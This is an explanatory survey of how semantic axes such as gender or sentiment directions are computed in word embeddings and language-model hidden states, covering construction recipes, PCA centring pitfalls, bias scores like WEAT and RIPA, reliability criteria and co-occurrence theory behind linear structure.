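# Are Semantic Axes in Learned Embeddings Reliable Enough to Read as Features?

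## What a semantic axis is and how one is computed

Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A semantic axis is a direction in the space of embeddings, with a meaning assigned to each end. Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" gives one such axis, and a researcher can then compute how far "nurse" or "engineer" lies toward either end. The same subtraction works for "bad" and "good", or "poor" and "rich". Social scientists use these axes to study stereotypes in large collections of text, engineers use them to look for bias in software, and people who study the internals of language models use them to find, and sometimes change, what a model represents.

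Researchers disagree about what the scores mean. Some treat an axis as structure that the model learned, others as a measuring instrument that needs checking against human judgments, and others as mostly a product of the words the analyst picked. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some of it arises because "the gender axis" can refer to several different computations, which can return different directions from the same words.

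### Words as vectors

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers (often a few hundred) that stands for a word, a sentence or some other item. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method that learns these numbers from a prediction task. In one version, the program predicts a word from the four words before it and the four words after it. In the other, it uses a single word to predict the words around it, up to ten positions away. After each prediction, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Two words that typically have the same neighbours require the same predictions, so their vectors end up close together.

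GloVe, the other method common in this literature, works from counts of how often words occur together. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) relies on an earlier proof that a common form of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics, which is roughly what GloVe does too. Both methods therefore learn from which words appear near each other. No one labels a word as feminine or pleasant during training, so an axis for gender or sentiment can only come from patterns of use.

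Everything that follows needs a few operations on vectors. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself:

$$u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d, \qquad \|v\| = \sqrt{v \cdot v}$$

Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

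The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. A vector's projection is its position along an axis. If $g$ is an axis of length 1, the projection of $v$ is $v \cdot g$. For example, if $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $g = (1, 0)$, the projection is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling $v$ to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. Only the projection depends on the vector's length, which matters when choosing between the two scores. Many analysts avoid this choice by first scaling every word vector to length 1, which makes the scores equal.

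A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions. A single axis spans a one-dimensional subspace, and two axes span a plane. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, describe a subspace $B$ by perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ and write the part of $v$ that lies inside it as

$$v_B = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v \cdot b_j)\, b_j$$

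Subtracting $v_B$ from $v$ leaves a vector with no component in the subspace. This is debiasing by projection, and they built a gender axis to do it.

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a lender. A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding text, so a word no longer has a single position to measure. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to put the words of interest into sentence templates and take their vectors from those sentences. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a contextual vector for every token, called a hidden state.

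To compute an axis in a model's hidden states, an analyst marks the two ends, or poles, with example texts instead of seed words. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for instance, generates 50 texts that exhibit a concept and 50 that lack or oppose it, and computes the axis from the model's hidden states on the two groups. With either seed words or texts, the axis is a direction that runs from one group of vectors to the other.

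### Where the idea comes from

Placing words on a line between opposites is much older than word2vec. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and two colleagues published the semantic differential, in which people rate a word on scales between opposed adjectives, such as sweet and bitter or fair and unfair. Across large collections of ratings they found three recurring dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Axes in embeddings are derived from text instead of ratings, and one of the main empirical questions about them is how well they agree with human judgments.

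The modern version took off with vector arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues described in 2013 how taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point whose closest word, excluding the three input words, is "queen". Similarly, "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" leads to "smallest". In the first example, the difference between "woman" and "man" is already a semantic axis. The demonstration is a bit weaker than it sounds, because one of the input words could be the closest if they weren't excluded. It shows that the offset points in a useful direction, but the sum need not land on "queen".

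### Four ways to construct the axis

The simplest way to compute an axis is to subtract one word's vector from another's, as in $a = v_{\text{she}} - v_{\text{he}}$. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this axis to rank occupations, with homemaker and nurse near the "she" end and maestro and skipper near the other. They picked these pronouns because both are frequent and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also refer to mankind, act as a verb or appear in exclamations. The weakness of using a single pair is that the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two words, not just gender, so different pairs give different axes. For example, grandmother minus grandfather does not equal gal minus guy, partly because one can "grandfather" a regulation.

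Averaging over several pairs should cancel some of these quirks. With $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ the axis is

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The right-hand side is the average of one pole minus the average of the other, so it doesn't depend on how the words are paired. The analyst can therefore use groups of different sizes with no natural pairing, an advantage that Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) point out in *VERB*. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, built a general tool on this method. They collected antonyms from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, had crowdworkers confirm that the words were opposites, and ended up with 732 axes. To make each axis depend less on two particular words, they proposed adding each seed word's nearest neighbours (ten in their tests) to its pole before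 averaging. A word's score is its cosine with the axis.

Averaging only removes quirks that vary from pair to pair. If every feminine seed word is rarer than its masculine partner, the mean reflects frequency as well as gender, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove the frequency difference.

A third recipe trains a linear classifier, a rule that assigns a vector $v$ to one pole when $w \cdot v$ exceeds some threshold and to the other pole when it doesn't. The boundary between the two sides is flat, and the vector $w$, perpendicular to it, serves as the axis. This can differ a lot from the difference of averages, because a classifier also takes account of how the vectors scatter. In linear discriminant analysis, one standard classifier, the axis is

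$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages of the two groups and $\Sigma$ describes the scatter within each group. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and that each group has a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. Along the line joining the averages the groups sit about one standard deviation apart and overlap heavily. The classifier discounts the noisy first coordinate and returns roughly (0.01, 1), along which the groups are five standard deviations apart. The two axes, both computed from the same data, are about 44 degrees apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows real hidden states with this pattern: the two groups overlap considerably along the line through their averages, while a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

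The classifier is not necessarily the better choice when there are few examples. A flat boundary can almost always separate twenty seed words in a 300-dimensional space, however they are labeled, even at random. Perfect separation of the seeds is therefore no evidence that the axis is related to the concept. For such evidence, the classifier has to work on words it was not trained on.

The last recipe uses principal component analysis, or PCA. Picture the data as a cloud of arrows starting from one point. PCA finds the single direction that accounts for as much of the arrows' total squared length as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. For pair differences $d_i = x_i - y_i$, the top component is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

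$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i \cdot u)^2$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to ten gendered pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. One component accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction. PCA has an advantage over a plain average because it also measures how much of the variation the axis leaves out, and it can provide a second or third direction if the analyst wants a larger subspace. Because PCA uses squared distances, a pair with an unusually long difference vector influences a principal component more than it influences a mean.

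PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive, since $u$ and $-u$ fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025) is a software framework for steering language models, which means adding a vector to their hidden states to change the output. It computes the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and flips the axis if the positive average is lower.

All four recipes remain in use. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the widely used constructions for hidden states as the mean of paired differences, PCA on the differences, the difference of group averages, and the normal vector of a classifier. On the same paired examples, the mean of paired differences and the difference of group averages are the same vector, by the identity above.

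### Centring, or how PCA can lose the concept

Standard PCA first subtracts the mean from the data. This is usually harmless, but when the data are differences between paired embeddings, it can remove the semantic axis the analyst is looking for.

Two pairs with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) share the direction (1, 0), with a little noise in the second coordinate. Without centring, the squared projections on (1, 0) add up to 2 and those on (0, 1) add up to 0.08, so the top component is (1, 0), with 2 / 2.08, or about 96%, of the total squared length. Centring subtracts the average difference, (1, 0), and leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The top component is then (0, 1), which is pure noise but accounts for 100% of what is left. An analyst who looked only at the percentages would think the second result was better.

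Bolukbasi and colleagues do centre their data, but within each pair. From each word they subtract the midpoint of its own pair, $\mu = (x+y)/2$, which leaves

$$x - \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y), \qquad y - \mu = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)$$

Each pair thus contributes two vectors, plus and minus half its difference. These vectors average to zero, so the centring step in ordinary PCA changes nothing and preserves the shared direction.

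| Input to PCA | Vectors in the example | Top component | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair differences, uncentred | (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 96% |
| Pair differences, centred across pairs | (0, 0.2), (0, −0.2) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| Words, centred within each pair | ±(0.5, 0.1), ±(0.5, −0.1) | (1, 0) | 96% |

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove the general version: for sets of two words, the method is PCA on a properly centred matrix, and the entries of that matrix reduce to half the pair differences. Written out, the matrix that Bolukbasi's method decomposes is

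$$C = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}$$

which is the uncentred matrix of differences up to a constant, and constants don't affect directions. Centring across pairs decomposes a different matrix. With $\bar d$ for the average difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^{\top} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top} - \bar d\,\bar d^{\top}$$

The formula subtracts the last term, which is the shared direction. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022), a paper on PCA in general, explains that when the top uncentred component lies along the average, centred PCA in effect starts from the second component. The same happens in the toy example.

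Centring across pairs also makes the result depend on the order of the words within each pair. If the first pair is she–he but the second is written he–she, the second difference becomes (−1, 0.2). The average is then (0, 0.2), subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the gender direction is the top component again. The uncentred and within-pair versions don't have this problem, because $d\,d^{\top}$ is the same for $d$ and $-d$.

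The literature is not careful about centring, though Rathore and colleagues correctly note that differences don't need it. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) presents PCA on stacked differences and PCA on words centred within pairs as two separate methods, and *EasySteer* offers both as options. By the algebra above, they give the same axis unless the software centres the stacked differences, as standard PCA routines generally do. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) assume that their he–she differences are "zero-mean centered across pairs" but then write down the uncentred matrix. Both can be right only if the differences already average to zero, in which case the pairs would have no average gender direction. Their headline figure, that the first component captures about 48% of the variance, means different things depending on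 whether the differences were centred.

The same ambiguity affects advice about which method to prefer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the mean difference, PCA and a classifier on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On a multiple-choice test of corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), steering with the mean difference reached 90% accuracy, the classifier 82% and PCA on the differences 68%. In their plot of the corrigibility data, the positive and negative examples varied along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA axis. They also note that if every pair had the same difference, the top component would be undefined because nothing varies. That is true of PCA centred across pairs, but uncentred PCA would return the shared difference exactly. Their result is therefore good evidence against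 centred PCA but little evidence about the version that Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector. Adding it to the negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector $v$. The theorem is correct, but it restates the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error. It doesn't establish whether the resulting axis tracks the intended concept.

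### From axis to score

There are several ways to turn a word's position on an axis into a number. Much of the literature on gender uses three of them, which are more similar than they look.

DirectBias, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, summarises a whole set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations. With $g$ as the gender direction,

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^{c}$$

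The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c = 0$, any overlap with the axis counts in full, however small, and at $c = 1$, words count in proportion to their cosine. For 327 occupations in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, DirectBias with $c = 1$ was 0.08. Later authors mostly use the per-word version without the absolute value, so the sign shows which way a word leans along the axis.

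The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Because single words are noisy, WEAT uses small baskets of them. The association of a word $w$ with attribute sets $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant words, say) is

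$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The full test then compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$. Its effect size is the difference between their average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the association over all the target words:

$$\frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{t \in X \cup Y}\, s(t,A,B)}$$

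The effect size for flowers versus insects on pleasantness was 1.50, out of a maximum of 2. The original study on people found 1.35, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the 1.50 is based on variation between words and the 1.35 on variation between human subjects.

No axis appears in the WEAT formula, yet there is one inside it. Scale every vector to length 1, writing $\hat w$ for the scaled version of $w$, and the cosines become dot products:

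$$s(w,A,B) = \hat w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \hat a - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \hat b\right)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the two pole averages, which is how SemAxis computes an axis, applied here to unit-length vectors. The SemAxis score differs only in that it also divides by the length of that axis. A researcher who distrusts semantic axes but accepts WEAT is therefore inconsistent.

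The third score is RIPA, the relational inner product association of Ethayarajh and colleagues. Its axis $b$ is the top principal component of the pair differences, and the score is the plain dot product $w \cdot b$, without scaling the word to length 1. For a single pair this is

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = w \cdot \frac{x - y}{\|x-y\|}$$

They deliberately leave the word vector's length unchanged. In their analysis, under idealised conditions, a one-pair RIPA score from word2vec is proportional to $\log \frac{p(w|x)}{p(w|y)}$, a measure of how much more often $w$ occurs near $x$ than near $y$. If the vectors are normalised, the score loses this relation to co-occurrence in the text. They also argue that WEAT overestimates associations for reasons related to word frequency.

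A small example shows how the scores relate. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6) and "he" be (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and let "nurse" be (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.8 and with "he" 0.6, so the WEAT association is 0.2. For DirectBias, the difference between the seeds is (0.2, −0.2), and its dot product with the scaled "nurse" is again 0.2. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, show that this holds for any single pair of normalised seeds:

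$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \hat w \cdot (\hat x - \hat y)$$

They treat the two as one measure from then on, although their version of DirectBias doesn't divide by the length of the seed difference, here about 0.28. The original formula uses a cosine, which does divide by that length and gives 0.71. The factor is the same for every word on the axis, so it can't change a ranking or a sign. It can change a comparison between axes, because the division increases scores more when the seeds are close together, as "she" and "he" are here.

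RIPA for the same word is 1.41. If "nurse" were (4, 0), twice as long in the same direction, RIPA would double, while WEAT and DirectBias would not change. With several seed pairs, WEAT and DirectBias also differ from each other, because WEAT averages the seeds and DirectBias takes a principal component.

A score of zero does not mean neutral on any of these scales. In the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of zero, with "female" farther from zero. They guessed that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. The difference between two words' scores is safer to interpret than the sign of one word's score.

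### What it would take to call an axis reliable

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and an axis can pass on one while failing on another.

An axis is consistent if words keep about the same scores when the analyst changes the seeds, the form of a word, the training data or the training run, none of which should matter. Zhang and colleagues test some of these changes. A word's score should rarely change much when woman–man replaces she–he as the seed pair, or when "professors" replaces "professor". "Surgeon" fails the first test because RIPA scores it as male with she–he and as female with woman–man.

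An axis is valid if its scores track the concept it is named after. Zhang and colleagues test this too, by checking whether "lioness" scores as female and whether traits stereotyped as feminine, such as "compassionate", do as well. These checks cover two different concepts, word meaning and stereotype. An axis that puts "nurse" at the feminine end could measure stereotype well and meaning badly, so an analyst who claims validity needs to specify which one the axis is meant to measure. A perfectly consistent axis can still be invalid. If the seed words at one pole are all common and those at the other are all rare, the axis may consistently measure word frequency instead of the intended concept.

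An axis has a functional role if the model's own computation depends on it. Whether it does is barely a question for a static embedding on its own, which is just a lookup table after training. The question applies to systems that take the vectors as input, and especially to the hidden states of a language model, since later layers may not use the information an analyst can read from them. To establish a functional role, researchers have to intervene by removing the component along the axis, or adding to it, and checking whether the output changes as expected for the concept.

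A useful score must be consistent and valid. That is enough for a sociologist who uses an embedding to study stereotypes in newspapers, because she is studying the newspapers and not the embedding. Calling the axis an interpretable feature of a model is a stronger claim. The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to several kinds of object, from individual neurons to components of circuits, all of which a researcher can intervene on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a feature as a match between something inside the model and some external condition, and says the model uses this match to carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a structure whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept. Under definitions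 like these, a high correlation with human ratings is not enough without evidence that the axis plays a causal role in the model.

An axis that passes the causal test may still be only one of several representations of a concept. Researchers have found a direction in hidden states that pushes a model toward or away from refusing requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that this doesn't make it the only or the complete representation of refusal, which a model may spread over many layers and components. Likewise, evidence that an axis represents gender or sentiment doesn't show that deleting the axis would remove the concept from the model.

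## The view that axes are real structure learned from language

On the most optimistic view of semantic axes, the gender direction is in an embedding before anyone looks for it. Words for women and words for men appear in consistently different contexts, training turns that difference into a direction, and the seed words only help the analyst find it. If so, the vector differences between gendered word pairs should point roughly the same way, and different embedding methods should put words in a similar order along the gender axis. There should also be a mathematical reason why training creates such directions.

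### The founding evidence

Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence in 2016. To check whether the dominant component behind their gender direction was an effect of using only ten pairs, they repeated the calculation on ten random vectors with 300 dimensions, the same number as their embedding, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. Random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component accounts for roughly a tenth of the total variance and the shares fall off gradually. With the gendered pairs, the drop after the first component was much steeper. This is a weak test because it only shows that the ten differences are related, and they could still share something besides gender.

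Another test used words from crowdworkers, who listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender from each list. They then used each seed pair as a simple classifier of these words by gender, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. The she–he classifier, for instance, labels a word female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he".

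| Seed pair | Accuracy on definitional words | Accuracy on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

These are good results for classifiers made from two words each, but the pairs may not all measure the same thing. Mary–John does better on stereotypes than on definitions, while female–male does the opposite. With only 100 words per list, a gap of ten points could be partly chance.

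For a more graded test, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared occupations' projections on word2vec's she–he axis with the judgments of ten crowdworkers, who labelled each occupation stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.51. They also ranked the occupations with GloVe vectors trained on web pages instead of news, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the word2vec ranking. The direction therefore isn't specific to word2vec or Google News. But the correlation between the two embeddings was much higher than the correlation between word2vec and the crowdworkers, so the embeddings probably share something that the human ratings don't contain.

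The scores also reflect more than simple counts of phrases. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Counting those phrases would make "nurse" a masculine word, yet the embedding places it at the feminine end. For supporters of this view, that suggests the model has learned something about how people use "nurse" across many contexts. (Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies from the she–he axis, and these have proved more controversial.)

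### Why co-occurrence produces directions

The mathematical argument starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

During training, word2vec keeps two vectors for every word, a word vector $v_w$ and a context vector $c$ for when the word appears as a neighbour of another. Analysts usually discard the context vectors afterwards. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that, with enough dimensions, the common form of word2vec reaches its optimum when

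$$v_w \cdot c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

where $k$ is the number of random words that the program uses as negative examples for each real neighbour. Now subtract this equation for "woman" from the one for "man". Both $\log k$ and $p(c)$ cancel, which leaves

$$(v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}) \cdot c = \log \frac{p(c\,|\,\text{man})}{p(c\,|\,\text{woman})}$$

Suppose "beard" fills 0.8% of the positions around "man" and 0.1% of those around "woman". It is eight times as frequent near "man", so its dot product with the difference vector is $\log 8$, or about 2.08. A context word equally common near both gets $\log 1 = 0$, and one eight times as frequent near "woman" gets −2.08. The dot product of any context word with the difference vector thus gives that word's log ratio.

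This identity concerns context vectors, but analysts compute their scores by projecting word vectors, such as those of "beard" or "nurse". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) connects the two by assuming, in effect, that each context vector is a scaled copy of the corresponding word vector. That assumption yields the log-ratio formula for RIPA scores.

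In their later paper on bias, Ethayarajh and colleagues checked how closely real vectors follow this formula. For each word, they used counts from Wikipedia to compute the gender score that exact factorisation would give, then compared it with the score in a word2vec embedding trained on the same text. For 200 neutral words, the average absolute score was nearly the same in the corpus (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Negative scores mean feminine, so "nurse" became more feminine, going from −0.190 to −1.047, and "architect" switched from feminine to masculine, going from −0.063 to 0.162.

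They attribute the increase to second-order similarity, where two words end up close together if they share many neighbours, even when they rarely appear side by side. The corpus scores depend on two constants that they could only estimate, so the amount of amplification is uncertain. But the same constants apply to neutral and stereotyped words, so a bad estimate wouldn't easily explain why only one group moved. The axis does come from the text, but it exaggerates what the text contains for the words that bias researchers care about most.

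### When two pairs share a direction

One pair always gives a direction. For "the gender direction" to mean anything, king–queen has to give roughly the same direction as man–woman. The inventors of GloVe conjectured that this happens when the two pairs have the same ratios,

$$\frac{p(c\,|\,\text{king})}{p(c\,|\,\text{queen})} = \frac{p(c\,|\,\text{man})}{p(c\,|\,\text{woman})} \quad \text{for every context word } c$$

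Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for word2vec with exact factorisation, $v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}$ equals $v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}$ if the ratios match. In that case, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose dot product with every context vector is zero. The context vectors span the whole space, so this vector must be zero.

This condition is very demanding, and real text violates it. "Bee" is surely much more common near "queen" than near "king", with no similar imbalance between "woman" and "man", so the theorem explains approximate parallelism at best.

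The same paper derives a consequence that is easier to test. Define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of a pair as $\text{csPMI}(x,y) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y)$. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors is a decreasing linear function of their csPMI:

$$\lambda \|v_x - v_y\|^2 = -\text{csPMI}(x,y) + \alpha$$

Pairs with the same difference vector are the same distance apart, so they must have the same csPMI. Across 14 types of analogy, accuracy did fall as csPMI became more variable, with a correlation of −0.70. Vector arithmetic solved 95.4% of analogies between common countries and their capitals, where csPMI had a variance of 0.345, but only 9.2% of analogies between countries and currencies, where the variance was 4.008. Accuracy was 83.6% in the "family" category, which consists of gendered pairs such as boy and girl and had a fairly high variance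 of 2.897.

Word frequency could produce some of the correlation, so it is weaker support than it looks. A typical country and its capital co-occur thousands of times in Wikipedia, while the median country and its currency co-occur 19 times, and rare pairs have noisier vectors. The direct test of the distance formula gave a correlation of 0.50, so csPMI accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in squared distances. *Analogies Explained* (Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales, 2019) gives a rival proof that derives linear analogies from words that paraphrase one another. An advantage of this proof is that it writes out the error terms, which are rarely zero in a real corpus.

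### What word2vec learns when dimensions are scarce

All of this assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, but they can't, because an embedding has a few hundred dimensions and the table has tens of thousands of rows. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a serious problem for the textbook derivation. With 200 dimensions and 10,000 words, the best least-squares approximation to the PMI table solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, while word2vec solved 68.0%. PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a least-squares fit wastes its capacity on those pairs.

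They replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation and chose a convenient weighting of the word pairs. Training then amounts to factorising a different table,

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{p(i,j) - p(i)p(j)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(i,j) + p(i)p(j)\right)}$$

Let $r$ be the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. PMI is $\log r$, and $M^\star$ is $2(r-1)/(r+1)$. When $r = 8$, PMI is 2.08 and $M^\star$ is 1.56. For pairs of words that never co-occur, PMI is minus infinity but $M^\star$ is only −2, so these pairs no longer dominate.

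With this table, Karkada and colleagues could solve for the whole course of training. Starting from very small random vectors, the program learns the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ in order of decreasing eigenvalue until it runs out of dimensions. Factorising $M^\star$ directly, without any training, scored 66.3% on the analogies, nearly as high as word2vec. This is probably the best support for the realist view from static embeddings, because word counts determine the vectors almost completely, up to a rotation that leaves every projection unchanged, and no analyst's choice of seed words enters the calculation.

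However, the top three components that word2vec learned first corresponded to people's names, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia, rather than to gender. Differences such as man minus woman are mixtures of several components. When Karkada and colleagues stacked about 30 difference vectors for one relation, the result looked like random noise plus a single strong shared direction. As they added dimensions, the embedding first captured more of the shared signal and later mostly noise. Relations with a stronger signal also gave better analogies. The shared direction fits the one large component that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, and the noise means that a single word pair gives an imprecise estimate of that direction.

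The ratio formula also holds less well with the new table. One context word might have $r = 4$ for "man" and $r = 0.5$ for "woman", and another might have $r = 16$ and $r = 2$. Both are eight times as strongly associated with "man", so the difference in PMI is 2.08 for each. With $M^\star$, the difference is 1.87 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The log ratio is therefore a useful but inexact guide to what an axis contains in real embeddings.

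### Words as bundles of attributes

Why should there be a shared signal at all? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a simple model in which one has to appear. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, and noun or adjective. Write $\alpha_i^{(k)} = \pm 1$ for attribute $k$ of word $i$. If each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others, the probability of two words co-occurring contains one factor per attribute, and PMI becomes a sum:

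$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \sum_k \log P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Factorising a table of this kind gives every word a vector of the form

$$v_i = u_0 + \sum_k \alpha_i^{(k)} u_k$$

with one fixed vector $u_k$ for each attribute. Changing a word from masculine to feminine always adds $2u_{\text{gender}}$, whether the word is "king" or "actor". In this model gender is literally a direction, and analogies hold exactly however weak or strong the attributes are.

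The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work when researchers delete every sentence in which both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", occur together. With eight attributes, the model has 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in its co-occurrence table. Deleting every masculine–feminine pair affects only 256 entries, and the rest still contain the gender pattern. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the pairs for each family of analogies from Wikipedia co-occurrence counts, accuracy barely fell. This is good evidence that the direction reflects regularities across the whole vocabulary and not just the text that links a few seed words.

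The independence assumption is much harder to accept. Under this assumption, being royal has the same effect on the contexts of words for men and words for women. The model also leaves out ambiguous words like "bank" and attributes that form a hierarchy. For research on stereotypes, its biggest omission is degrees of gender, since a word in the basic model is either feminine or masculine. The model explains why "king" and "queen" differ as they do, but researchers mostly use axes to give graded scores to words like "nurse" that are not feminine by definition.

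### The linear representation hypothesis

The same idea applied to language models is called the linear representation hypothesis. Roughly, it claims that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. Take pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that are identical except for one concept, and let $\phi$ be the model's representation. The hypothesis requires a single vector $v$ such that, for every pair,

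$$\phi(x') - \phi(x) = \alpha v, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The factor $\alpha$ can vary between pairs, so the differences need the same direction but not the same length. Linear analogies also require the same length.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the best-known formal version in 2023. It starts from how a language model chooses its next token. The model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the preceding text $x$ and an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$. It follows that

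$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{queen}\,|\,x)}{\Pr(\text{king}\,|\,x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

This is very similar to the PMI identity, except that the context is the whole preceding text rather than one neighbouring word. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definition, under which a concept $W$ has a linear representation $\bar\gamma_W$ in the output vectors if $\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha \bar\gamma_W$ with $\alpha > 0$ for essentially all pairs of tokens $Y(0), Y(1)$ that differ only in $W$.

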